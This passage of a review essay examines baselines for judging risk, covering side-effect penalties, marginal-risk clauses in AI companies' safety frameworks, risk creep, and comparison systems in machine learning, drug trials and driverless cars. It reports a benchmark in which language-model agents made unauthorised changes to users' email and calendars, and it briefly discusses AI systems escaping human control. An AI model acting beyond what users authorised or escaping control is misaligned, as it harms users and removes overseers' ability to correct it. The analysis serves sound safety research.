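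In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues replied to this kind of worry by saying that the baseline describes what happens by default, which need not be safe. Doing nothing may end badly, but the agent doesn't cause that outcome, so it isn't a side effect. This is reasonable for a robot that nobody depends on, but much less convincing once a passenger has handed over the wheel, for the same reason that the owner who never feeds a dog seems to harm it. Whether inaction is a neutral default depends on what other people rely on the agent to do, which the formula doesn't include.

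A technical version of the problem arises in rollouts, which simulate what follows an action. If a rollout has an agent do nothing after it jumps, the simulated agent can't prepare to land, so the rollout predicts a bad fall that the real agent would avoid. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plans instead.

Lindner and colleagues also describe environments in which small causes have large effects. Almost any movement alters the later weather, so nearly every action counts as a large deviation from inaction. A high β then stops the agent from doing anything, but lowering it may allow serious harm. One remedy is to compare how probable each future is with and without the action, averaging over disturbances that the agent didn't cause. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had built a penalty that worked this way.

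### Work since 2021

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline in small simulated worlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a world based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one version, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the agent's shortest path. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get past, and so rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. Adding a side-effect penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so leaving them there counts as no impact, while smashing the vat counts as damage. The researchers had to add a separate reward for empathy, which raised the rate to 99.8%.

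Other work uses inaction to judge what an agent does, without training the agent to stay close to that baseline. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the expected value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent as the line between beneficial and detrimental results. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this line without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second level, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. If the two levels were 100 and 0, a result of 99 would be a minor loss, and a result of 10 would mean that the agent had undone most of what people had achieved. The first level assumes that people carry on without the agent, so it includes ordinary human progress.

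*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes insurance in which an agent pays for the risk of each action minus the risk of a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator can't see the price and then choose a default that lowers it. The proposal partly answers the objection about the driver, because the default can be a cautious action instead of no action. It is theoretical, and its guarantees depend on estimates of each action's consequences.

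No published experiment appears to have compared the three baselines in current language-model agents. One obstacle is computing power, since the exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is unworkable beyond gridworlds. The closest test is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), where a penalty modelled on attainable utility reduced ethical violations by language models in text-based games. The games had no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations.

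Researchers have measured side effects in language models with a different baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of changes that the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage:

collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

The minus sign means removing authorised changes from the set of changes made. Some harmless bookkeeping changes were also exempt. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. They were most common when the request was ambiguous, for example when a user asked the model to forward an email and two messages fitted the description. The correct response was to ask which one, but the models made a change first in 38.8% of such runs.

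A list of permissions avoids the problem of the vase on the belt, because a change that the user asked for never counts as damage. But somebody has to write the list for every task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Nothing in the simulated office changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is the same as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The test therefore can't show whether a model would interfere with changes that other people were making.

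## Risk measured against systems already in use

A penalty for side effects compares an agent's action with doing nothing. People who approve new machines more often look at how much risk a machine adds compared with those already in use. GAMAB, a European transport rule, allows no added risk. If a railway's old signals lead to four deaths a decade, the new ones may lead to no more than four. Because the rule applies to the system overall, the new signals can be less safe at level crossings if they are safer elsewhere by at least as much.

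Under GAMAB, a safer system becomes the standard for the next one, so the permitted risk can fall but never rise. This works because a railway removes its old signals when it installs new ones, whereas a new AI model usually joins the models already available. An eleventh model that is as safe as the other ten would pass a GAMAB test, yet it could increase the total number of accidents.

GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. The nearest precedent it finds is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several others already work with the same virus. Those laboratories have strict regulators, but AI companies mostly don't.

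### Four baselines for an AI model

Suppose researchers ask inexperienced volunteers to do a harmless imitation of a dangerous laboratory task, and 25% succeed with help from a new AI model. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI, only books and search engines | 10% | 15 points |
| The company's previous model | 18% | 7 points |
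| One competitor's model | 21% | 4 points |
| The most helpful AI already available | 24% | 1 point |

A company that won't release any model adding more than 5 points would hold this one back under the first two baselines and release it under the others. GovAI also lists human performance as a possible baseline.

The first baseline measures what AI as a whole has added to the risk, and it does not change when companies release new models. In practice it is usually the technology of 2023, which already included capable chatbots. A company can most easily test against its own previous model, because it controls both systems, but that comparison measures only the risk added by the newest model.

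*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that when a baseline includes today's AI, it is often unclear whether a company should count its own existing systems or only its competitors'. If companies count their own, one that has already released a dangerous model will find it easier to justify the next one.

The same paper recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. If 100,000 people a year die of heart attacks and 10 of shark attacks, a 5% rise in each means 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year and one more shark attack death every two years.

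The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most testing for a release that exceeds the best closed models and much less for one well below them. It adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines, and warns that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow. The company can't recall copies once people have them, so the model also stays in the baseline that everyone else uses.

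### What the companies' frameworks say

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and the safeguards they will apply. GovAI found 13 such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Comparison in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
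| Anthropic | Another developer that reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | Another developer's high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | What could happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Existing tools and information, including open-weight models |
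| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparison clauses would let them lower safeguards they had already promised. Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison earlier, to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards. GovAI is less sure that Microsoft and Amazon are referring to competitors' models.

Under Meta's test, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without it. If we read this literally and two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model is critical, because the catastrophe could happen without it, through the other model. The counterfactual account of harm has the same difficulty with the two gangsters.

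In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, compared fixed and moving baselines. A fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent, but it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI, and it could hold back a careful company while others carry on with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids both problems but may allow "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. The Forum called the choice between them an open question.

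According to GovAI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its systems from theft and similar threats. It is less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for safety risks.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Only an extreme emergency could justify loosening the restrictions. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception for cases where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

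Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. In early December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It describes the old policy as a promise to keep absolute risk acceptable "without regard to" other developers. That overstates the contrast, because the old policy had already included the exception for competitors for more than a year.

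The new policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument, it has to publish

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors',
- how that comparison affected its assessment,
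- any benefits of keeping or advancing its models, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument that a model adds little risk beyond systems already in use plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed that the August 2026 report covers both.

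Anthropic still uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons if it could replace scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to recruit in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. So Anthropic could recognise that a model is dangerous by comparing it with the models of 2023, then justify releasing it by comparing it with competitors' current models.

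Some of the policy's comparisons make Anthropic more cautious. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models until it can do so. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay until it can make a strong safety case for its own models, but this commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

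OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it that month. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it complies with new laws, but said its framework for severe risks remained the foundation.

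Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In September 2025 it removed a line from its safety framework saying that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. GovAI noted that a weaker version of the idea remained. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score because the new version let it justify releasing a model by citing a small increase in risk relative to competitors.

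Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision improves the framework overall but still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports in its summary that DeepMind still expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the industry adopts them broadly.

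### The argument for matching a competitor

Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for their clauses, which we can set out as an argument:

1. A competitor has released a model that is as capable of helping with some dangerous task as ours.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. People who want that help can get it from the competitor's model.
4. Stricter safeguards on our model would therefore prevent very little harm.
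5. Safeguards take time and money, and a careful company that falls behind loses influence over how the industry develops.
6. So we may lower our safeguards to something nearer the competitor's level.

The frameworks don't mention the money, but GovAI thinks companies may worry about it.

Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse our model and its strict safeguards stop all of them. If all 100 move to the competitor's model and a tenth of them succeed, there are 10 successful attacks. Lowering our safeguards would leave the number at 10, so the argument works in this case.

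If only 70 of them know about the competitor's model and manage to use it, our strict safeguards keep the number of attacks at 7. Lowering the safeguards raises that number to 10, a 43% increase. GovAI doubts that everyone would switch, because some attackers won't know which model is the most helpful and an open-weight model may be difficult to set up. GovAI thinks another necessary condition is even less likely to hold, namely that using two models together gives an attacker no advantage over using one.

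The first two premises are hard to check. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still trying to determine whether the model needed them. A company judging a competitor's model may have to rely on publicity that exaggerates what the model can do, and some of the competitor's safeguards are secret. The company will then tend to overestimate the model's abilities and underestimate its safeguards. Both mistakes make it easier for the company to justify lowering its own safeguards.

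Premise 3 is about people who seek out dangerous help, so it doesn't apply to accidents. Suppose a competitor's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, and ours does so once in every ten million. If the competitor's chatbot has 100 million conversations and ours has 200 million, theirs gives 100 dangerous answers and ours gives 20. Lowering our safeguards to the competitor's level would raise our number to 200 and the total from 120 to 300, and the existence of a worse chatbot would do nothing to offset the added harm to patients who use ours.

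Risks can also compound. GovAI gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If a second such model is added and the two are independent, there is a 1.99% chance that at least one escapes. Several escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour, which would make the combined risk greater than the separate risks suggest.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a less careful developer helps less than it seems to. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10 on some scale. If one drops to 5, the others can drop to 6 and still be more protective. If it then drops to 3, they can drop to 4. The least careful company therefore sets the level for everyone. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk should rule out the worst cases if OpenAI assesses them correctly.

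### When several developers impose the same risk

Some critics reject marginal risk as a defence altogether. They argue that a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't excused by another laboratory's equally poor security. This is surely right, but marginal analysis leads to the same conclusion in this example. Adding either laboratory to the other raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk.

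A related objection is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If five companies each impose the same small risk, each company's share is about a fifth of the total, and dividing an unacceptable risk by five rarely makes it acceptable. The one-fifth figure is an approximation that holds only when the risks are small. If each company independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of *n* companies causes one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the last company adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to it.

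| Risk from each of five developers | Total risk | Added by the fifth developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 10% | 41.0% | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |
| 80% | 99.97% | 0.13 points |

This makes the critics' case stronger. Above a certain point, each developer's marginal risk falls as the world becomes more dangerous, because a catastrophe is already likely without it. In the last row all five developers could correctly report a marginal risk of 0.13 points while the total is close to certainty. (Real models use similar technology, so their failures are probably not independent, and the exact figures would differ.)

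GovAI compares an AI company that measures its risk against systems already in use to the owner of one of five asbestos mines. A man works in all five, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the man would have become ill without working in that owner's mine, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it may also find it particularly hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

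Companies can reply that the overall risk from AI would be higher if they didn't exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company was founded on the theory that it could reduce risk in this sense (Amodei, 2026). He argues that publishing safety methods and attracting people who care about them pushes competitors to improve. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

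The critics also say that marginal analysis discourages cooperation. A company that takes its competitors' behaviour as given may overlook how it influences them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's policy makes the opposite prediction, that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

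In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. If competitors slow down too, that would be some evidence that their behaviour was less fixed than a marginal analysis would have assumed.

### How small increases accumulate

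Suppose companies release twenty models one after another, and each raises the risk of some disaster by 5% over the level just before it. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its original level.

| Releases | Risk, starting from 100 | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 265 | 5% | 165% |

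If each release is compared only with the one before it and adds 5% to the risk, the twentieth release looks no worse than the first, although the risk has grown to about 2.65 times its original level. With a fixed baseline and the same 5% limit, the second release would fail, because its risk would be 10.25% above the original level.

A company can exploit a moving baseline without hiding anything. If it wants to release a model that would raise the risk by 20%, it can reach the same level through four releases that each add about 4.7%, and all of them would pass. The risk rises faster when several companies release models. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk grows by about 10% a month and is 3.3 times its original level after a year.

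These sums assume that nothing offsets the increases. Better defences, such as faster vaccine production, could lower the risk between releases, and AI may help to build them. Measuring risk against a moving baseline can't show whether that has happened.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed the companies' policies and found that they were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that with a post-AI baseline every model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers should

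1. state which of the two baselines they are using,
2. be more open about the factors that affect the risk, and
3. prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first recommendation takes almost no effort, and a company could easily go further and report both figures. In the invented laboratory test, a regulator would learn far more from "15 points above no AI and 1 point above the best AI available" than from either number alone. The third recommendation is much harder to follow because no single company controls the total. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. That would work like GAMAB, provided that the industry didn't lower its baseline first.

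### Estimating the risk without AI

Reporting the increase over a pre-AI baseline requires an estimate of how much harm there would be without AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as a process in which analysts first build scenarios that trace the causes leading from a hazard to a harm, and then estimate the risk numerically.

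A simple model of cyberattacks might multiply the number of criminal groups that try an attack, the share that succeed and the damage from each success. Analysts can then estimate each of these quantities twice, as in this invented example.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt the attack each year | 200 | 300 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Damage from each success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
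| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $60 million |

The marginal risk of AI in this example is $40 million a year. AI raises the number of attempts by half, the success rate by 60% and the damage by a quarter, which together triple the total risk. An error in any of these estimates changes the total by the same proportion.

Records of past attacks can help with the first column, but they become less useful each year. Criminals and defenders both use AI now, so recent records describe the world with AI. We can't observe what attacks would look like today without it, and a figure from 2022 is only a rough substitute. If crime would have grown even without AI, that figure would be too low, and the model would overestimate how much of the damage is due to AI.

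Loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system escapes or acts against the people running it, don't have a historical record of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts them with biological and cyber threats, which have precedents. Without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI system is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk and a percentage increase can't be calculated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends thresholds based on marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and distinguishes them from new dangers such as rogue AI. A company can still compare its chance of losing control with a competitor's, but finding that both are 1% wouldn't show that either model is safe.

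## Choosing a fair comparison system

Companies that compare their AI models with a competitor's can choose which competitor to use, and people who test drugs, software and driverless cars have a similar choice. A badly chosen comparison system can make almost any new product look good. Suppose the city with the road plan wants new software for its traffic lights, and a supplier claims its product cuts waiting times by 20% compared with an older system. The comparison is fair if the older system passes five tests.

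1. It is what the city would really use instead. Beating fixed timers means little if the city scrapped its timers years ago.
2. It does the same task under the same conditions. If engineers try the new software during the school holidays and the old one in term time, lighter traffic may explain the improvement.
3. Somebody runs it competently. Engineers who spend a month tuning the new software and leave the old one on its factory settings are partly measuring their own effort.
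4. The engineers measure both systems the same way. Waiting times from road sensors aren't comparable with drivers' own estimates.
5. The supplier chooses it before knowing the results. Otherwise the supplier can try six older systems and mention only the one that did worst.

Choosing the comparison system after seeing the results can make new software look better through luck alone. Suppose the software is exactly as good as each of six older systems, and is tested against each one in a trial that has a 5% chance of showing a clear win by accident. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

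### Weak opponents

Physicists describe how fluids move with partial differential equations, which computers solve approximately using numerical methods that specialists have refined for decades. Many researchers have tried to get answers faster with machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that compared the speed of the two approaches on equations related to fluids. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and 2 were doubtful.

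The reviewers applied two rules. One is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also save time by being less accurate. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to get an answer with an error of 0.1%, but only 1 second to get one with an error of 5%. A machine-learning solver takes 2 seconds to get an answer with an error of 5%. Without this rule, an article could report that the machine-learning solver is 50 times as fast, even though it takes twice as long as the standard solver at the same accuracy.

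The other rule is to compare with a method that is efficient for the problem being solved. One article used a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Three more reported the result against a weaker baseline in the abstract and against a stronger one later in the text, where fewer people would see it.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. They mostly chose highly cited articles, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is more representative and probably too low, because the reviewers counted an article as following the rules when they weren't sure. It also depends on their judgement of which numerical methods are efficient. Articles with strong baselines tended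 to report smaller gains.

A researcher can make an unfair comparison without being dishonest. Someone who has spent two years on a new solver knows how to get the best results from it, and may never have used the older one.

### Trials that a drug's maker pays for

In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues published *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, a review of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies sponsored most of the trials, and in 90% of the sponsored trials the reported overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the sponsor.

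Heres and colleagues pointed to doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results as possible sources of bias. For example, a trial can choose the right rival drug for comparison but give it at the wrong dose. If the dose is too low, the drug won't work well, and if it is too high, the drug will cause unnecessary side effects.

A sponsor's drug can also win because it is better. *Maintenance of response with atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia* pools five trials sponsored by Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and four of the paper's authors worked for the company. In those trials, patients who had responded to olanzapine kept their improvement better than patients on quetiapine, risperidone or ziprasidone. *Anti-depressive effectiveness of olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone*, a trial funded by the Research Council of Norway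 and a Norwegian hospital, found no substantial differences in how well the same four drugs relieved depression. Because the two papers measured different outcomes, both results may be right.

There is also evidence against a general sponsor effect. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* compares blinded trials, where patients and doctors don't know who is taking which drug, with open trials, where they do. It reports that neither kind favoured the sponsor's drug on average, measured by how many patients stopped treatment for any reason. That measure leaves little room for interpretation, whereas a company summarising a trial can choose which of several results to emphasise.

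A sponsor can also choose which trials to publish. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* lists studies that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. It marks two trials of aripiprazole and two of ziprasidone as unpublished, so a doctor who searched the journals would not have found them.

### Placebos and existing drugs

A placebo is a dummy treatment, such as a pill with no active ingredient, and an active control is a drug doctors already use. Suppose 30% of patients recover on a placebo, 50% on the existing drug and 45% on a new one. A company could truthfully advertise that the new drug works, because it does 15 percentage points better than the placebo, even though five more patients in every hundred would recover on the existing drug.

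Comparing a drug with a placebo tests whether the drug has any effect beyond those of patients' expectations and natural recovery. A placebo is a good choice when no proven treatment exists. When one does exist, patients would otherwise take that treatment rather than a placebo, and withholding it from people who are seriously ill may be unethical. Researchers can sometimes avoid withholding it by giving everyone the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo.

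An active control lets a doctor decide which drug to prescribe, but only if the older drug is known to work. *Pharmacotherapy for Borderline Personality Disorder* describes a trial that compared olanzapine with asenapine, without a placebo group. The two drugs did about equally well. Nobody had shown that either helps people with this disorder, so the result could mean that both work or that neither does. The review adds that even if asenapine had clearly done better, it would have been uncertain whether patients benefited at all.

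Many active-control trials test only whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points. A drug with a recovery rate of 46% passes against one with 50%, the next passes with 42% against 46%, and after five such steps the newest drug has a recovery rate of 30%, the same as the placebo. This is the same moving-baseline problem that arises with AI models. A trial comparing the new drug, the old drug and a placebo would reveal the decline, if it is ethical to run one.

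### People as the comparison system

A model that scores 70% on a medical exam does better than students who average 60% and worse than specialists who average 85%. The specialists' average also depends on whether they can look things up, how long they have and whether they have any reason to try hard. The claim that a model is "better than humans" is therefore incomplete without a description of which humans were tested and under what conditions.

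In 2025 Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models, using a checklist for designing, running and reporting them. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI. The checklist is mostly standard good practice from the social sciences, and researchers could go through it before recruiting participants.

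Sometimes nobody can mark the answers, whoever gives them. When a government invites companies to bid for a contract, two officials typically score each bid separately and then settle their differences. No official record says what the correct scores were. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a pilot that replaced one of the two officials with GPT-4o. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) They compared how often the two reviewers were inconsistent, on 200 synthetic bids:

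marginal risk = inconsistency of AI and human − inconsistency of two humans = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 points

Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the new process. Their comparison passes several of the tests. The government would otherwise use two officials, and both kinds of pair scored the same bids under the same protocol. The researchers also avoided training the AI on past decisions, which would have made it agree with people for the wrong reason.

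But reviewers can agree without being accurate. Two reviewers who both favour well-known companies will agree and be unfair to everyone else. A second reviewer is there partly to notice what the first one missed, so a slightly lower rate of disagreement could mean the reviewers are catching fewer mistakes. Hiding known errors in some of the bids and counting how many each pair found would test this directly.

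Second, the researchers argue that 2.8% is below an acceptance threshold of 5%. That threshold applies to the new pair's total inconsistency, not to how much it differs from two humans. A pair with a rate of 4.9% would also have passed, despite being inconsistent 63% more often than the officials.

### Driverless cars: counting the same crashes

Waymo's driverless taxis probably have the best-documented human baseline of any AI system. The company runs them in several American cities and publishes their mileage. Its peer-reviewed study of their first 56.7 million driverless miles found 79% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, according to Claims Journal (2026), and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction at 85% for suspected serious injuries. Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes and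 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their main difficulty was that Waymo had to report almost any contact, including scratches, while the records for human drivers contain only crashes reported to the police. More than half of American crashes are never reported to the police.

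The researchers therefore read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They judged that 64 of 372 driverless Waymo incidents were or might be reportable.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
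|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |

The same cars on the same journeys look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers or less than a third as dangerous, depending on the comparison. An early study, cited in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), seems to have made the kind of comparison that makes the cars look more dangerous. It claimed that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers, based on 42 crashes reported in California between 2014 and 2016. California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd counted only the police-reportable crashes of Google's self-driving cars and found a rate 64% below that of human drivers.

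Human crash rates vary just as much with what counts as a crash. Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the human rate as 65 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles, and criticises some assumptions that inflated it. The police-reported rate for all drivers in the San Francisco area was 2.4 crashes per million miles.

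Judging from a written description whether a crash is reportable is subjective, and the companies write the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to reports from every driverless operator. In 46% of the crashes where the official form named a police agency, the model labelled the crash unreportable and the description never mentioned the police. So the figure of 64 may be too low.

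The researchers judged 64 of Waymo's 372 incidents reportable, and that count would have to be far too low to change the conclusion, because Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if 203 were reportable. A harsher test than the researchers' own also counts the incidents they judged too minor but that had some police involvement. Across all companies, 16% of the incidents judged too minor had police involvement, which would be about 49 of Waymo's. Adding those brings the total to 113, or 2.26 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

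Injuries are also hard to compare because a human-driven car always has somebody in it, while a driverless car may be empty. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Somebody who wants to know how well the car drives should leave empty cars out, but a city that wants to know how many people will be hurt should include them, because they put fewer people at risk. Teoh and colleagues add that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis increase traffic.

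Even towing isn't comparable between driverless and human-driven cars. Companies often tow a driverless car because it can no longer drive itself, even when the damage is slight, so counting every towed car as a serious crash would make driverless cars look worse.

There were no deaths in the 50 million miles, but that is weak evidence that the fleet is safer. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would still have had roughly a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

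### Driverless cars: which human drivers?

The widest baseline is every driver in the United States. According to Waymo, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes for every million miles driven in 2022, and 3.3 vehicles involved in them. The numbers differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles have crashed, which is one for every 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. A rate of 1.28 is 61% lower than that, but someone who used 1.9 by mistake would report a 33% reduction.

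National crash rates are a poor baseline. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) says they are often not comparable because roads, vehicle age and definitions of crash severity differ. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the insurance institute's study, so the researchers excluded freeways from the figures for human drivers and used only the urban areas where Waymo operated.

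| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on two Waymo crashes, so it shows very little. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco. The choice of streets is another likely reason, because the institute's baseline covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

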